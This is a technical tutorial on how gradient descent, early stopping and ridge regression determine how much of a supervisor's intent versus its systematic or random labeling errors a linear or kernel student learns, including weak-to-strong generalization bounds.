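# How the implicit bias of optimizers shapes what models learn from flawed supervision

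## Flawed labels and the choice among solutions that fit them

In supervised learning, a model, called the student, learns a task from examples paired with answers, called labels. A photograph may come with the word "cat", an essay with a grade, and a pair of chatbot replies with a mark for the one a rater preferred. The labels come from a supervisor, which may be a person, an older model or a written rule. Supervisors make mistakes, and a modern student is usually large enough to reproduce every label in its training set, including the wrong ones. Many different students could do that equally well and still disagree about new examples. The one we get depends on the training procedure. The procedure's implicit bias is its tendency to produce some of these equally good fits rather than others, even though the objective doesn't favor them.

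### What a label is made of

Write f(x) for the label the supervisor meant to give an input x, and g(x) for the label the supervisor actually gave. The difference is e(x) = g(x) − f(x), so that

g = f + e.

Here f is the supervisor's intent, e is the supervisor's error, and g = f + e is the recorded label. A teacher who thinks an essay deserves a 4 but records a 5 has f = 4, e = 1 and g = 5. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) uses this decomposition without assuming that the errors average out to zero or are independent, since real errors often violate both assumptions.

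Suppose the teacher meant to type a 4 but hit the key next to it. This is a random error, because nothing about the essay predicts it. A second teacher who never mistypes but gives long essays more credit than the rubric allows makes a systematic error. A person or a student model can predict that error from the essay's word count.

The terms "random error" and "systematic error" come from the science of measurement. JCGM, the committee that maintains the field's standard terms, defines random error as the part that varies unpredictably when someone repeats a measurement. CEOS's *Systematic Error*, a glossary entry from a committee of satellite agencies, defines systematic error as the part that stays constant or varies predictably. Machine learning needs a slightly different test, because most training sets contain only one label per input. The test is whether the input predicts the mistake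 and whether the student can learn the connection.

Real graders can favor length. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) took ten reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and padded them with repeated headings, copied abstracts and other filler, raising the average length from 268 words to 755. They then randomly assigned 458 experienced reviewers to judge either an original or its padded version. The padded versions scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale. Since the padding added nothing useful, the extra half point is an error that can be predicted from the word count.

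Outside an experiment, it is harder to show that a correlation between length and score is a flaw in the labels. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, found a rank correlation of 0.73 between length and human score in 1,000 school essays. A rule that used only length, calibrated on 100 graded essays, agreed with the human graders better than any of 18 open-weight language models that graded from the rubric alone. But students who have more to say write more, so some of that correlation may reflect what the graders meant to reward. The same doubt applies to the comparisons that companies use to train chatbots, where *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) recounts that annotators tend to pick the longer answer.

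More fundamentally, the labels can't settle such doubts because, as Li and Cai point out, one can add any function h to f and subtract it from e without changing any label. Suppose one teacher wants sound arguments but is unknowingly swayed by length, while another sincerely considers length a merit. They may give identical grades. The credit for length belongs to e in the first case and to f in the second, but a training procedure that receives only the grades will treat both cases alike. So no such procedure can favor the intent *because* it is the intent. If a student ends up closer to f than its labels were, the cause must be either a difference in form between f and e that the procedure responds to, or something the student acquired elsewhere, such as in earlier training on other data.

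### Fitting everything, and what that leaves open

A student's behavior depends on a set of adjustable numbers, called its parameters or weights. The training loss measures how far the student's outputs are from the labels, for instance as the average squared difference. It compares the student only with g, not with the intent f.

Gradient descent is the standard way to reduce the loss. It starts from initial weights, computes the direction in which the loss rises most steeply, takes a small step the opposite way, and repeats. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Large models are trained with a stochastic version, SGD, which estimates the direction from a few examples at a time.

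A model with more weights than training examples is overparameterized and can typically drive the training loss to zero. Fitting every label exactly, including the wrong ones, is called interpolation. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) proves that even a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n inputs of d numbers each.

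In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. One network, a small version of the Inception design with about 1.6 million weights, reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on new ones. They then replaced every training label with a class drawn at random and trained the same network again with the same settings. It again reached 100% on the training images, but it scored 9.78% on new ones, about what guessing would give. On ImageNet, which has over a million images and a thousand classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of random labels, even though nobody had tuned the settings for that purpose.

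These results show that training does not, in practice, confine large networks to a small and simple set of functions, which had been one possible explanation of why they generalize. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that a network confined to such a set could not have matched random labels, so its training error would have been high. Instead, the same network, trained with the same procedure, reached the same training accuracy on random labels as on true ones. The student trained on true labels learned to recognize animals and vehicles, while the one trained on random labels learned nothing it could use on a new picture. The ability to fit the labels therefore does not determine what a student learns.

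Zhang and colleagues also varied the fraction of corrupted labels from zero to one. The networks fitted the whole training set every time, including the wrong labels, and their error on new images rose steadily with the fraction corrupted, towards 90% when all the labels were random. At moderate levels of corruption, a network can therefore reproduce every wrong label it was trained on and still classify many new images correctly. It has learned the general pattern and memorized the wrong labels, meaning that it has stored them as isolated exceptions.

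All of these mistakes were random, though, so a model could fit them only by memorizing them. The experiments did not test mistakes that follow a pattern, such as a grader's preference for longer essays. A model that learns this preference will apply it to every new essay.

### One equation, two unknowns

The smallest example of implicit bias needs only school algebra. Take an automatic grader that computes

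score = w₁ × (quality of argument) + w₂ × (length in hundreds of words),

and train it on a single essay with argument quality 1, length 2 and grade 5. To fit this label the weights must satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Infinitely many pairs do. The pair (5, 0) rewards argument alone, (0, 2.5) rewards length alone, and (3, 1) and (1, 2) mix the two. All have zero training loss.

Gradient descent starts from (0, 0) and minimizes half the squared error with a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient is the error (prediction − 5) times the input (1, 2), so each step adds 0.1 × (5 − prediction) × (1, 2) to the weights.

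| Step | Weights (w₁, w₂) | Prediction | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | (0.5, 1) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | (0.75, 1.5) | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| 3 | (0.875, 1.75) | 4.375 | 0.625 |
| limit | (1, 2) | 5 | 0 |

The error halves each time. In general it shrinks by the factor 1 − η‖x‖² per step, as Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, work out for a single training example; η is the learning rate and ‖x‖² the sum of the squared inputs, here 1 + 4 = 5. (With a learning rate above 2/5 the error would grow instead.)

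Gradient descent from zero reaches (1, 2) because every step is a multiple of the input, which keeps the weights on the line through zero and (1, 2). That line meets the line of perfect fits at a right angle, so the meeting point is the solution closest to zero. We can check this directly, since every perfect fit has the form (1, 2) + s × (2, −1) for some number s, and the sum of its squared weights, 5 + 5s², is smallest at s = 0. The norm is the square root of that sum, so gradient descent has found the minimum-norm solution, even though the loss includes no penalty on the norm.

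Zhang and colleagues give the same argument for any number of examples. If the weights start at zero, they are always a weighted sum of the training inputs. When the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such sum fits all the labels.

If the teacher instead cared only about argument, the intent is (5, 0) and the one label is correct. The student fits that label perfectly, but it gives an equally well-argued essay of half the length a score of 1 + 2 = 3 instead of 5. Gradient descent put more weight on length because length was the larger input. If length is measured in pages of 400 words, the teacher's intent stays the same, but the training essay's inputs become 1 and 0.5, gradient descent ends at (4, 2), and the short essay gets 4.5.

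The solution also depends on the starting point, because gradient descent in a linear model goes to the perfect fit nearest its start. In the original units, a run that begins at (4, −2) also initially predicts 0 for the training essay, but it ends at exactly (5, 0). A student that begins from weights shaped by earlier training may therefore learn a different solution from the same label.

A student whose weights are parameterized differently may also reach a different solution. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) studies models that are linear in the input but build each weight as a product of several parameters. When these parameters start small enough, gradient descent ends near a sparse solution, one with few nonzero weights, that approximately minimizes a weighted sum of the weights' absolute values. In the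 essay example, with equal weighting, that solution is (0, 2.5), a grader that uses only length.

The rule holds less strictly for nonlinear models. In *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyze very small networks with the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero. When the inputs are random and of sufficiently high dimension, gradient descent finds a solution close to the minimum-norm one, but not identical to it. They note that earlier work had shown that no such general description exists for worst-case data.

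Sterkenburg and colleagues object to treating a small-norm solution as simple and therefore probably right, because they know of no theorem connecting the simplicity of an individual solution to its accuracy on new data. A preference for low norm is a substantive assumption about the world (or the data set), and calling it Occam's razor doesn't make it more likely to be true. A result from Zhang and colleagues supports their objection. On handwritten digits, preprocessing the images raised the norm of the minimum-norm solution from about 220 to 390, yet the test error fell by half, from 1.2% to 0.6%.

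### Stopping early, shrinking weights, and weak supervisors

Early stopping means ending training before the student has fully fitted the labels. In the essay example, stopping after two steps leaves the weights at (0.75, 1.5) and the prediction at 3.75. Gradient descent that stops early reaches a low training loss while the weights are still small, and *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) uses this to connect early stopping with an explicit penalty on squared weights. In practice the benefit varies. When Zhang and colleagues trained on ImageNet without other safeguards against overfitting, accuracy on new images peaked at 63.16% and ended at 59.80%, but on CIFAR10 they saw no benefit from stopping early.

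Weight decay shrinks all weights by a small fraction at every step. For plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding the penalty ½λ(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss, where λ sets its strength. With λ = 1, the essay grader's weights settle at about (0.83, 1.67), and it predicts 4.17. Weight decay of ordinary strength does not always stop a large network from interpolating. The small Inception network fitted random labels even with weight decay, although AlexNet failed to converge under the same conditions.

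Both techniques give up some fit, so they are not strictly breaking ties. In the one-essay example, they scale down argument and length by the same proportion. With many examples, some components of the labels shrink much less than others, an effect known as spectral filtering. Neural networks also tend to fit correct labels before randomly wrong ones. This unevenness gives a training procedure a chance to separate f from e.

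Testing whether it does requires a case where f is known. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) proposed one in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, with the supervision of future, more capable AI systems in mind. They first train a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels and have it label new examples, where it makes some mistakes. They then train a larger model, the student, on those flawed labels, and another copy of the larger model on correct labels to see what the student could have achieved. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the copy trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the other two. Weak-to-strong generalization means that the student outperforms its supervisor.

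Such success isn't guaranteed. The student lowers its training loss by copying the supervisor, including its errors, and Burns and colleagues stress that a weak model's errors depend on the input, unlike random label noise. These errors are at least partly systematic, so a capable student might learn them as readily as the task. Do gradient descent, early stopping and weight decay still favor f over e, and what must be true of the intent, the error and the student for them to do so?

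## Early stopping and weight penalties in linear and kernel models

For a linear student trained on squared error, we can calculate exactly how much of f and how much of e it has learned at any point in training. The calculation shows that the inputs alone, not the labels, determine what the student learns first.

### One direction at a time

We return to the essay grader and add a second essay. Essay A still has argument quality 1, length 2 and grade 5. Essay B has quality 2, length 1 and grade 3. The loss is half the squared error, averaged over the two essays. To simplify the algebra, we let the learning rate shrink towards zero, so gradient descent becomes a smooth motion called gradient flow. Training time t is then the number of steps times the learning rate.

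Both predictions use the same weights, so an error on one essay also moves the prediction for the other. Write r for what remains of each error, the grade minus the prediction. The predictions p change at the rates

dp_A/dt = ½(5r_A + 4r_B) and dp_B/dt = ½(4r_A + 5r_B).

The 5 is the dot product of each essay's input with itself (1 + 4), and the 4 is the dot product of the two inputs (1×2 + 2×1). Adding the two equations shows that the average prediction approaches the average grade at rate 4.5. Subtracting them shows that the difference between the predictions approaches the difference between the grades at rate 0.5, one-ninth as fast. At t = 1 the student has learned 99% of the average grade but only 39% of the difference, so it predicts about 4.35 and 3.56.

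The same thing happens with n training examples. Collect the predictions in a list p and the labels in a list g, and let K be the table of overlaps, K_ij = (x_i · x_j)/n. Then

dp/dt = K(g − p).

An eigenvector of K is a pattern across the training examples that K only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. In the two-essay case the patterns are "both up together" and "one up, the other down". From here on λ stands for an eigenvalue, and μ for the strength of a weight penalty. Along an eigenvector, the gap between label and prediction shrinks at λ times its current size, so after time t a fraction exp(−λt) of it remains. A student that starts from zero has therefore learned the fraction

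1 − exp(−λt)

of the labels' component in that direction. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, write out this solution and show that ordinary gradient descent stays close to it when the steps are small. With steps of size η, the fraction after k steps is 1 − (1 − ηλ)^k. For the single essay, where λ = 5 and η = 0.1, that is 1 − 0.5^k, which is why the error halved at each step.

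This is a spectral filter that depends only on K and t. It multiplies g = f + e, so in any given direction it passes the same fraction of the intent f and the error e. No stopping time changes their proportions within that direction. Early stopping can separate them only if they lie along directions with different eigenvalues.

### Kernels, and why smooth functions usually come first

A kernel model extends this to curved functions. The kernel K(x, x′) is a fixed measure of how similar two inputs are, and the student's prediction is a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs. The Gaussian kernel, for instance, is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. During training, the prediction at x changes at the rate

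(1/n) × the sum over training examples of K(x, x_i) × (remaining error at x_i),

so an error on one example corrects the predictions for similar inputs too. The linear student is the special case K(x, x′) = x · x′. Part of the interest in kernels comes from the fact that extremely wide neural networks, set up in a particular way, train like kernel models.

In kernel models, the patterns are functions of the input. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) defines an eigenfunction φ, with eigenvalue λ, as a function for which the average of K(x, x′)φ(x′) over random inputs x′ equals λφ(x). This averaging is a kind of blurring, since it replaces each value with a similarity-weighted mixture of its neighbors' values. Blurring changes a slowly varying function very little. When a function oscillates quickly, nearby positive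 and negative values cancel, so its eigenvalue is small.

Statisticians often use the kernel K(x, x′) = min(x, x′) as an example, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its first eigenfunction is a quarter of a sine wave, with eigenvalue 0.405. The second is three quarters of a wave, with eigenvalue 0.045. The tenth is almost five full waves, with eigenvalue 0.0011, so the student takes about 360 times as long to learn it as to learn the first.

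The differences grow with the input dimension. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies a wide network that trains only its output weights, on inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. The eigenvalue of a component of degree k is of order 1/d^(k+1). In 100 dimensions, a quadratic component therefore takes on the order of 100 times as long to learn as a linear one.

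But which functions count as smooth depends on the data. Karkada and colleagues propose an approximate formula for kernels that don't change when the data are rotated. In it, the eigenfunctions are polynomials in the data's principal directions, and each eigenvalue is a coefficient set by the polynomial's degree, times the variance of each direction raised to that direction's power in the polynomial. They prove the formula for Gaussian data in two limiting cases and find that it predicts the eigenvalues of common kernels on real image sets well. For the kernel exp(x · x′), all the coefficients equal 1. A linear function along a direction with variance 0.01 then has eigenvalue 0.01, and a quadratic along a direction with variance 0.5 has eigenvalue 0.25, so the student learns the quadratic 25 times faster.

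If essays in the training set vary a lot in length but only a little in some measured sign of good argument, a linear model can easily learn to reward length faster than it learns to reward that sign.

### The same labels with two different intents

Suppose the labels have two components, each of size 1, one along a fast direction with λ = 1 and the other along a slow direction with λ = 0.01. At t = 5 the student has learned 1 − exp(−5) = 0.993 of the fast component and 1 − exp(−0.05) = 0.049 of the slow one.

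If the fast component is the supervisor's intent and the slow one is the supervisor's mistake, the student fails to learn 0.007 of the intent and learns 0.049 of the mistake. Its squared error, measured against the intent, is 0.007² + 0.049², or about 0.002. This is about 400 times smaller than the supervisor's squared error, which is 1.

If the slow component is instead what the supervisor meant, the student misses 0.951 of it and learns 0.993 of the mistake. Its squared error is 0.951² + 0.993², about 1.89, nearly twice the supervisor's.

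| Training time t | Fast component learned | Slow component learned | Squared error if the intent is fast | Squared error if the intent is slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.010 | 0.135 | 1.380 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.049 | 0.002 | 1.891 |
| 50 | 1.000 | 0.393 | 0.155 | 1.368 |
| 500 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.987 | 1.000 |

The labels are the same in both cases, so the student is also the same at every moment of training. By t = 500 it has learned nearly everything in the labels, so its error is close to the supervisor's in both cases, and the advantage at t = 5 and the harm are almost gone.

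When the intent is fast, the best time to stop is around t = 4, and any time from 3 to 10 works well. When the intent is slow, no stopping time brings the error noticeably below 1, and a student that stops early to be safe does worse than one that copies the supervisor.

### Why stopping removes most random error

If each label contains an independent error with mean zero and variance σ², the projection of the list of errors onto any direction of unit length also has variance σ². In the two-essay example, a single mistyped grade shifts both the average and the difference. With n labels, random error spreads evenly, in expectation, over n orthogonal directions.

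A smooth intent, by contrast, occupies few directions. For example, 1,000 labels might have 20 fast directions (λ = 1) that contain the whole intent and 980 slow ones (λ = 0.01) that contain none of it. At t = 5, the student has learned 99.3% of the intent but only 2.2% of the random error, measured by total squared size, mostly through the fast directions. By t = 500, it has learned 98.7% of the error. Early stopping is a good defense here, but it would also discard an intent that lay in the slow directions.

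In general, a direction in which the intent has size f_i contributes an expected squared error of

f_i² exp(−2λ_i t) + σ²(1 − exp(−λ_i t))².

The first term is the squared bias from the part of the intent that the student hasn't learned yet, and it falls with time. The second is the variance from the random error that the student has fitted, and it grows. The error in each direction would be lowest if the student learned the fraction f_i²/(f_i² + σ²) of it, which is most of it where the intent dominates and little where the noise does. But all directions share one stopping time, which comes close to this ideal when the intent's large components have large eigenvalues. Noisier labels usually call for stopping sooner, as *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (2026) also finds for eigenvalues that fall off as a power law.

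Splitting the error into two terms assumes that the mistakes average to zero. If a systematic error has size e_i in direction i, the squared error in that direction is (f_i exp(−λ_i t) − e_i(1 − exp(−λ_i t)))². The two terms inside the square can partly cancel or add up, depending on their signs. Collecting more labels from the same supervisor doesn't average e_i away.

### Choosing when to stop

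Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto (2007), in *On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning*, turned the bias-variance trade-off into a stopping rule for kernel models. They compare two runs of gradient descent that both start from zero, one trained on the actual sample of m examples and the other a hypothetical run trained on the whole population. The population run converges to the target function, while the sample run usually ends up overfitting. With a constant step size, after t steps the gap between the runs is at most a constant times t/√m, and the population run's distance from the target is at most a constant times t^(−r), where r is larger the more the target concentrates on large eigenvalues.

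Balancing the two bounds gives a stopping time of about m^(1/(2r+2)) steps. For r = 1 that is the fourth root of m, so going from 10,000 examples to 160,000 moves the stopping point from 10 steps to 20, ignoring constants. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting error rates aren't the best possible. The stopping time also depends on r, which is unknown in practice.

Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013), in *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, gave a rule for computing when to stop training from the data. They first show why stopping matters in a simulation with 100 evenly spaced inputs, a V-shaped target and noise of variance 1. For both kernels they tested, the error against the true function falls quickly, reaches its minimum by about step 20, and then rises as the model fits the noise.

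Their rule uses the eigenvalues λ_i of the kernel matrix, an estimate of the noise variance σ², and η_t, the sum of the step sizes so far. After some rearranging, it amounts to stopping just before

σ² × (1/n) × the sum of min(1, η_t λ_i) exceeds 1/(4e²η_t),

where e here is the number 2.718. The quantity min(1, η_t λ_i) is a rough version of the fraction learned in direction i, so the left side estimates how much noise the student has absorbed. The right side tracks a bound on the bias that remains. Raskutti and colleagues prove that for several standard families of kernels no method can improve on the resulting error by more than a constant factor in the worst case. For the min(x, x′) kernel, the bound on the error is proportional to (σ²/n)^(2/3), so eight times as many labels cut it to a quarter.

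They compared this rule with two others on 10,000 simulated data sets at each sample size. One trains on half the data and stops when the error on the other half starts to rise. The other uses Stein's unbiased risk estimate. The new rule did better than both with more than 50 examples, but it assumes that the target belongs to the family of functions the kernel describes, and they don't know how well it works when that assumption is false.

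Both papers define the target of these rules, f*, as the average label for each input, and the noise as whatever is left over, so the noise averages to zero by construction. If a whole pool of graders gives long essays an extra half point, that half point is part of f*. A theorem that guarantees convergence to f* therefore guarantees convergence to the graders' bias along with their intent.

The popular method of holding out some labels has the same weakness. In the example with fast and slow components, suppose the intent is on the fast one and the held-out labels come from the same supervisor, mistake included. The error on them is exp(−2t) + exp(−0.02t), which keeps falling as training continues, from 0.90 at t = 5 to practically zero at t = 500. Someone who trusts the held-out labels will therefore train to t = 500 and pass over the student at t = 5, whose error on the intended labels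 was 400 times lower. Held-out labels reveal overfitting to mistakes that don't recur in them, but detecting recurring mistakes requires some correct labels.

Other rules follow the discrepancy principle and stop training once the training error has fallen to the estimated size of the noise, on the reasoning that a closer fit would fit the noise. *A Smoothed Discrepancy Principle for Random Feature Methods and Neural Networks* (2026) develops a version that needs no held-out data and extends it to very wide networks. *Minimax-Optimal Early Stopping for SGD via the Discrepancy Principle* (2026) adapts the idea to stochastic gradient descent.

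In the two-component example, a person who knew that the mistake had squared size 1 would stop training at about t = 1.7. That leaves an error of 0.03 if the intent lies in the fast component and 1.63 if it lies in the slow one. So to choose a good stopping time, one has to know the direction of the supervisor's error as well as its exact size.

### The filter of a weight penalty

Ridge regression trains to convergence on the mean squared error plus μ times the sum of the squared weights. The penalty strength μ replaces the stopping time.

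We can find its filter one direction at a time. To produce a prediction of size c along a direction with eigenvalue λ, the student needs squared weights proportional to c²/λ, so a small eigenvalue makes a direction expensive. If the labels have size g there, the student minimizes

(g − c)² + μc²/λ.

Setting the derivative to zero gives c = g × λ/(λ + μ). The student learns only the fraction λ/(λ + μ) of g, however long it trains. For the single essay, λ = 5 and μ = 1, so the fraction is 5/6, which gives the earlier prediction of 4.17.

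Early stopping at time t and ridge with μ = 1/t have similar filters. Both depend only on the product λt:

| λt | Fraction learned with early stopping | Fraction learned with ridge, μ = 1/t |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.833 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.990 |

Early stopping and ridge nearly coincide in slow directions, where the fraction learned is close to λt under both. In fast directions, the unlearned remainder is exp(−λt) under early stopping and 1/(1 + λt) under ridge, so it shrinks much more slowly under ridge.

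The remainder under stopping is never larger than under ridge, and the fraction learned is never more than 1.2985 times as large. From these two inequalities, Ali and colleagues derive that stopping has no more bias than the matching ridge student and at most 1.2985² = 1.69 times the variance, so its total expected error is at most 1.69 times ridge's at every t. This holds for any inputs and any true weights, provided that the noise averages to zero, has the same variance everywhere and is uncorrelated between examples. The bound applies to error in the weights or in the predictions at the training inputs. For predictions at new inputs, they could prove it only on average over true weights that favor no direction.

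In practice the two methods are often even closer. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 weights, the largest ratio was 1.22, and the errors differed by less than half a percent when each method used its best setting. Momentum is a common modification in which each step carries over part of the previous one. Wang, Zhou and Fu (2022), in *The Implicit Regularization of Momentum Gradient Descent with Early Stopping*, find that momentum changes the matching time to √(2/μ) and tightens the bound to 1.54. For μ = 0.01, the matching time is about 14 instead of 100.

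Early stopping can also be described as a penalty. Ali and colleagues show that the student at time t is the exact solution of a penalized problem in which each direction has its own penalty, λ/(exp(λt) − 1). At t = 5 the penalty is 0.195 for the slow direction of the example and 0.007 for the fast one, whereas ridge with μ = 0.2 applies 0.2 to both. The early-stopping penalty depends on the data and fades as training goes on. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) uses it as a known case to test a method for measuring implicit penalties. Weight decay in a neural network is harder to describe because the directions themselves change during training.

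A kernel can also have a built-in penalty, even when none is added to the training loss. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, study labels where a fixed share follow a linear rule and the rest are coin flips. In high dimensions, their kernels split into a linear part, which can learn the rule, and a part that acts as if each training example had its own private direction. The student can store a coin-flip label in that example's private direction with hardly any effect on new inputs. Once it has fitted every label, its predictions on new inputs use the fraction s/(s + b) of each linear component, where s is that component's eigenvalue and b is the strength of the private part relative to the linear part. This is the ridge filter with b in place of μ.

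Whether stopping early helps depends on b. If b is small, the built-in penalty is too weak, and the student should stop before it fits every label. If b is large, the penalty is too strong, and the student improves throughout training but never does as well as it could have with a better kernel. At the boundary between the two, fitting every label, including the randomly wrong ones, gives a lower error than any stopping time for any of the kernels studied. So even purely random mistakes don't always justify stopping early.

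### When stopping beats ridge

Because the ridge filter's remainder decays slowly, ridge can't suppress the slow mistake without also losing a noticeable part of the fast intent. In the two-component example with the intent on the fast direction, the best penalty, μ = 0.1, leaves a squared error of 0.0165, while the best stopping time leaves 0.0019, almost nine times less.

Yao and colleagues had already pointed to this effect, known as saturation. Their bound on the bias of early stopping keeps improving as an intent becomes more concentrated on large eigenvalues. The corresponding bound for ridge eventually stops improving, because ridge leaves a remainder proportional to μ even in the easiest directions. But these are upper bounds, and a method may do better than the best bound proved for it.

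In *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) proved that for every problem in a broad class of linear problems and every ridge penalty, there is a stopping time at which gradient descent has, with high probability, at most a constant times the ridge student's error on new inputs. The constant may be larger than 1.69, but the result no longer requires true weights that favor no direction, as the earlier result for new inputs did. The proof has two cases. If the ridge student fits so many directions that its error is at least of the order of the noise, gradient descent can match it by not training at all. Otherwise, stopping at t = 1/μ is good enough.

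The reverse is false, since ridge can be much worse even with the best penalty. Suppose the eigenvalues fall off as 1/i², and let r again measure how strongly the true function concentrates on the large ones. Up to r = 1, the two methods do equally well. At r = 3, the worst-case error of stopped gradient descent shrinks as n^(−12/13), while on some problems ridge can't do better than n^(−4/5). Ignoring constants, that is a factor of between five and six with a million examples, and it grows with n. The advantage is real but modest, and it appears only when the function is already easy for the student.

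For flawed supervision, the assumptions matter more than the rates. The best prediction of the labels must be a linear function of the inputs. After rescaling, the input's components must be independent and have no heavy tails. The signal must not be overwhelmingly stronger than the noise, and a technical symmetry condition must also hold. Wu and colleagues rely on exact formulas that exist only for linear regression, and they say it is unclear how far the result extends. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) also proves bounds for stopped gradient descent with other losses, but notes that the sharper comparisons are for squared loss.

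Most importantly, the theorem assumes that the noise averages to zero at every input, which rules out systematic error. If the supervisor's mistake is a linear function of the input, it becomes part of the "true" weights. The theorem then compares how well the two methods recover the intent and the mistake together, so a more efficient learner is no safer. When the intent lies along the slow direction, stopping at t = 5 gives a squared error of 1.89 against the intent, and ridge with μ = 0.2 gives 1.60. Ridge has the lower error here only because it has learned less of the mistake.

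## Which errors a linear student inherits

Early stopping and ridge regression multiply each component of the labels by a fraction that doesn't depend on the labels. For any student trained this way, an exact formula gives the part of the supervisor's error that the student inherits. The same formula shows when the student will be more accurate than its supervisor, and why nobody can tell whether it will be from the labels alone.

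### The inheritance formula

If T denotes the whole training procedure, a student trained on labels g makes the predictions Tg. The procedure is linear if training on the sum of two sets of labels gives the sum of the two students' predictions. Li and Cai list several linear procedures: gradient descent from zero with a fixed stopping time, ridge regression with a fixed penalty, kernel ridge regression, and least squares on fixed features. The procedure is no longer linear if the stopping time is chosen using held-out labels or if training changes a network's features. Starting from nonzero weights adds an offset that has to be handled separately.

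Since g = f + e, the student predicts Tf + Te, and its error against the intent is

Tg − f = Te − (I − T)f,

where I leaves the labels unchanged. The first term, Te, is what the student inherits from the supervisor's error. The second, (I − T)f, is the part of the intent that the student would miss even if every label were correct. In the earlier example with a fast intent and a slow mistake, these two terms had sizes 0.049 and 0.007 when training stopped at t = 5.

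Let ‖h‖² stand for the average of h(x)² over all inputs, and ⟨h, k⟩ for the average of h(x)k(x). The student's mean squared error is then

‖Te‖² + ‖(I − T)f‖² − 2⟨Te, (I − T)f⟩.

Because of the last term, a supervisor's mistake can cancel a shortcoming of the student. In Li and Cai's smallest example, the student halves every label and the intended label is 1. Given the correct label, the student predicts 0.5, a squared error of 0.25. Given the wrong label 2, it predicts 1. So a grader who exaggerates the differences between essays may supervise a heavily penalized student better than a grader who is always right. The example also shows that a student can do worse than its supervisor even when it is able to represent the intent.

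### Mistakes that the student cannot represent

The last term vanishes for every possible intent and error only if T is an orthogonal projection. Least squares with unlimited data is of this kind. Among all the functions that the student can represent, it picks the one closest to the labels. Write P for the part of a function that the student keeps and Q for the part it discards. The supervisor's squared error is ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖², and the student's is ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qf‖². The gain, meaning the supervisor's error minus the student's, is therefore

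‖Qe‖² − ‖Qf‖².

The student does better than its supervisor if it discards more of the mistake than of the intent.

Suppose a grader means to reward only the quality of the argument, q, but unknowingly gives as much credit for length, l. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. The labels are q + l, and the student sees only q. Length equals 0.6q plus a remainder with variance 0.64 that q doesn't predict, so the student learns 1.6q. Its mean squared error against q is 0.36, compared with 1 for the grader's labels, so hiding length removes 64% of the error. The remaining error is extra credit for argument quality, which the student learns because good arguments tend to come in longer essays.

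In this example, we could have read the gain off the labels. The mean squared difference between the labels and the student's predictions is 0.64, which is also how much better the student is. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call this difference the misfit. They consider a student that keeps the features from its earlier training and learns only a final layer on top of them. The functions available to it must form a convex set, which means that any mixture of two of them is also available, and the intent must be one of them. They then prove that

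student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

The proof uses the geometry of three points: the labels, the student and the intent. The student is the point closest to the labels in the convex set of available points. Moving a little way from the student towards the intent stays inside that set, so it can't bring us closer to the labels. The angle at the student is therefore at least 90 degrees, which means the squared distance from the labels to the intent is at least the sum of the other two squared distances. If the student can choose any linear final layer, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the gain equals the misfit.

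In experiments on synthetic and real data, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain closely matched the misfit. They also extended the bound to students that see only n examples and can't represent the intent exactly. If the best available function has a squared error of ε, the bound loosens by terms of order √ε and n^(−1/4). These terms can be large, since √ε is 0.1 when ε is 0.01. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification with cross-entropy loss. For students whose functions don't form a convex set, the paper uses mixtures of k students, which adds an error term that vanishes as k grows.

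A student benefits from features that can express the intent but not the supervisor's mistakes. Greater flexibility is not an advantage in itself, because a student that can fit the labels exactly has zero misfit and zero gain. If the student in the example could also see the length, it would learn q + l and be no better than the grader.

For the same reason, a supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to how accurate its student will be. Li and Cai describe two cases in which the supervisors' average squared error is 5, made up of components of size 4 and 1. In both cases, the student cannot represent a part of the intent with squared size 2. If the student can represent only the smaller component of the supervisors' error, its own error is 2 + 1 = 3, which is lower than theirs. If it can represent only the larger component, its error is 2 + 4 = 6.

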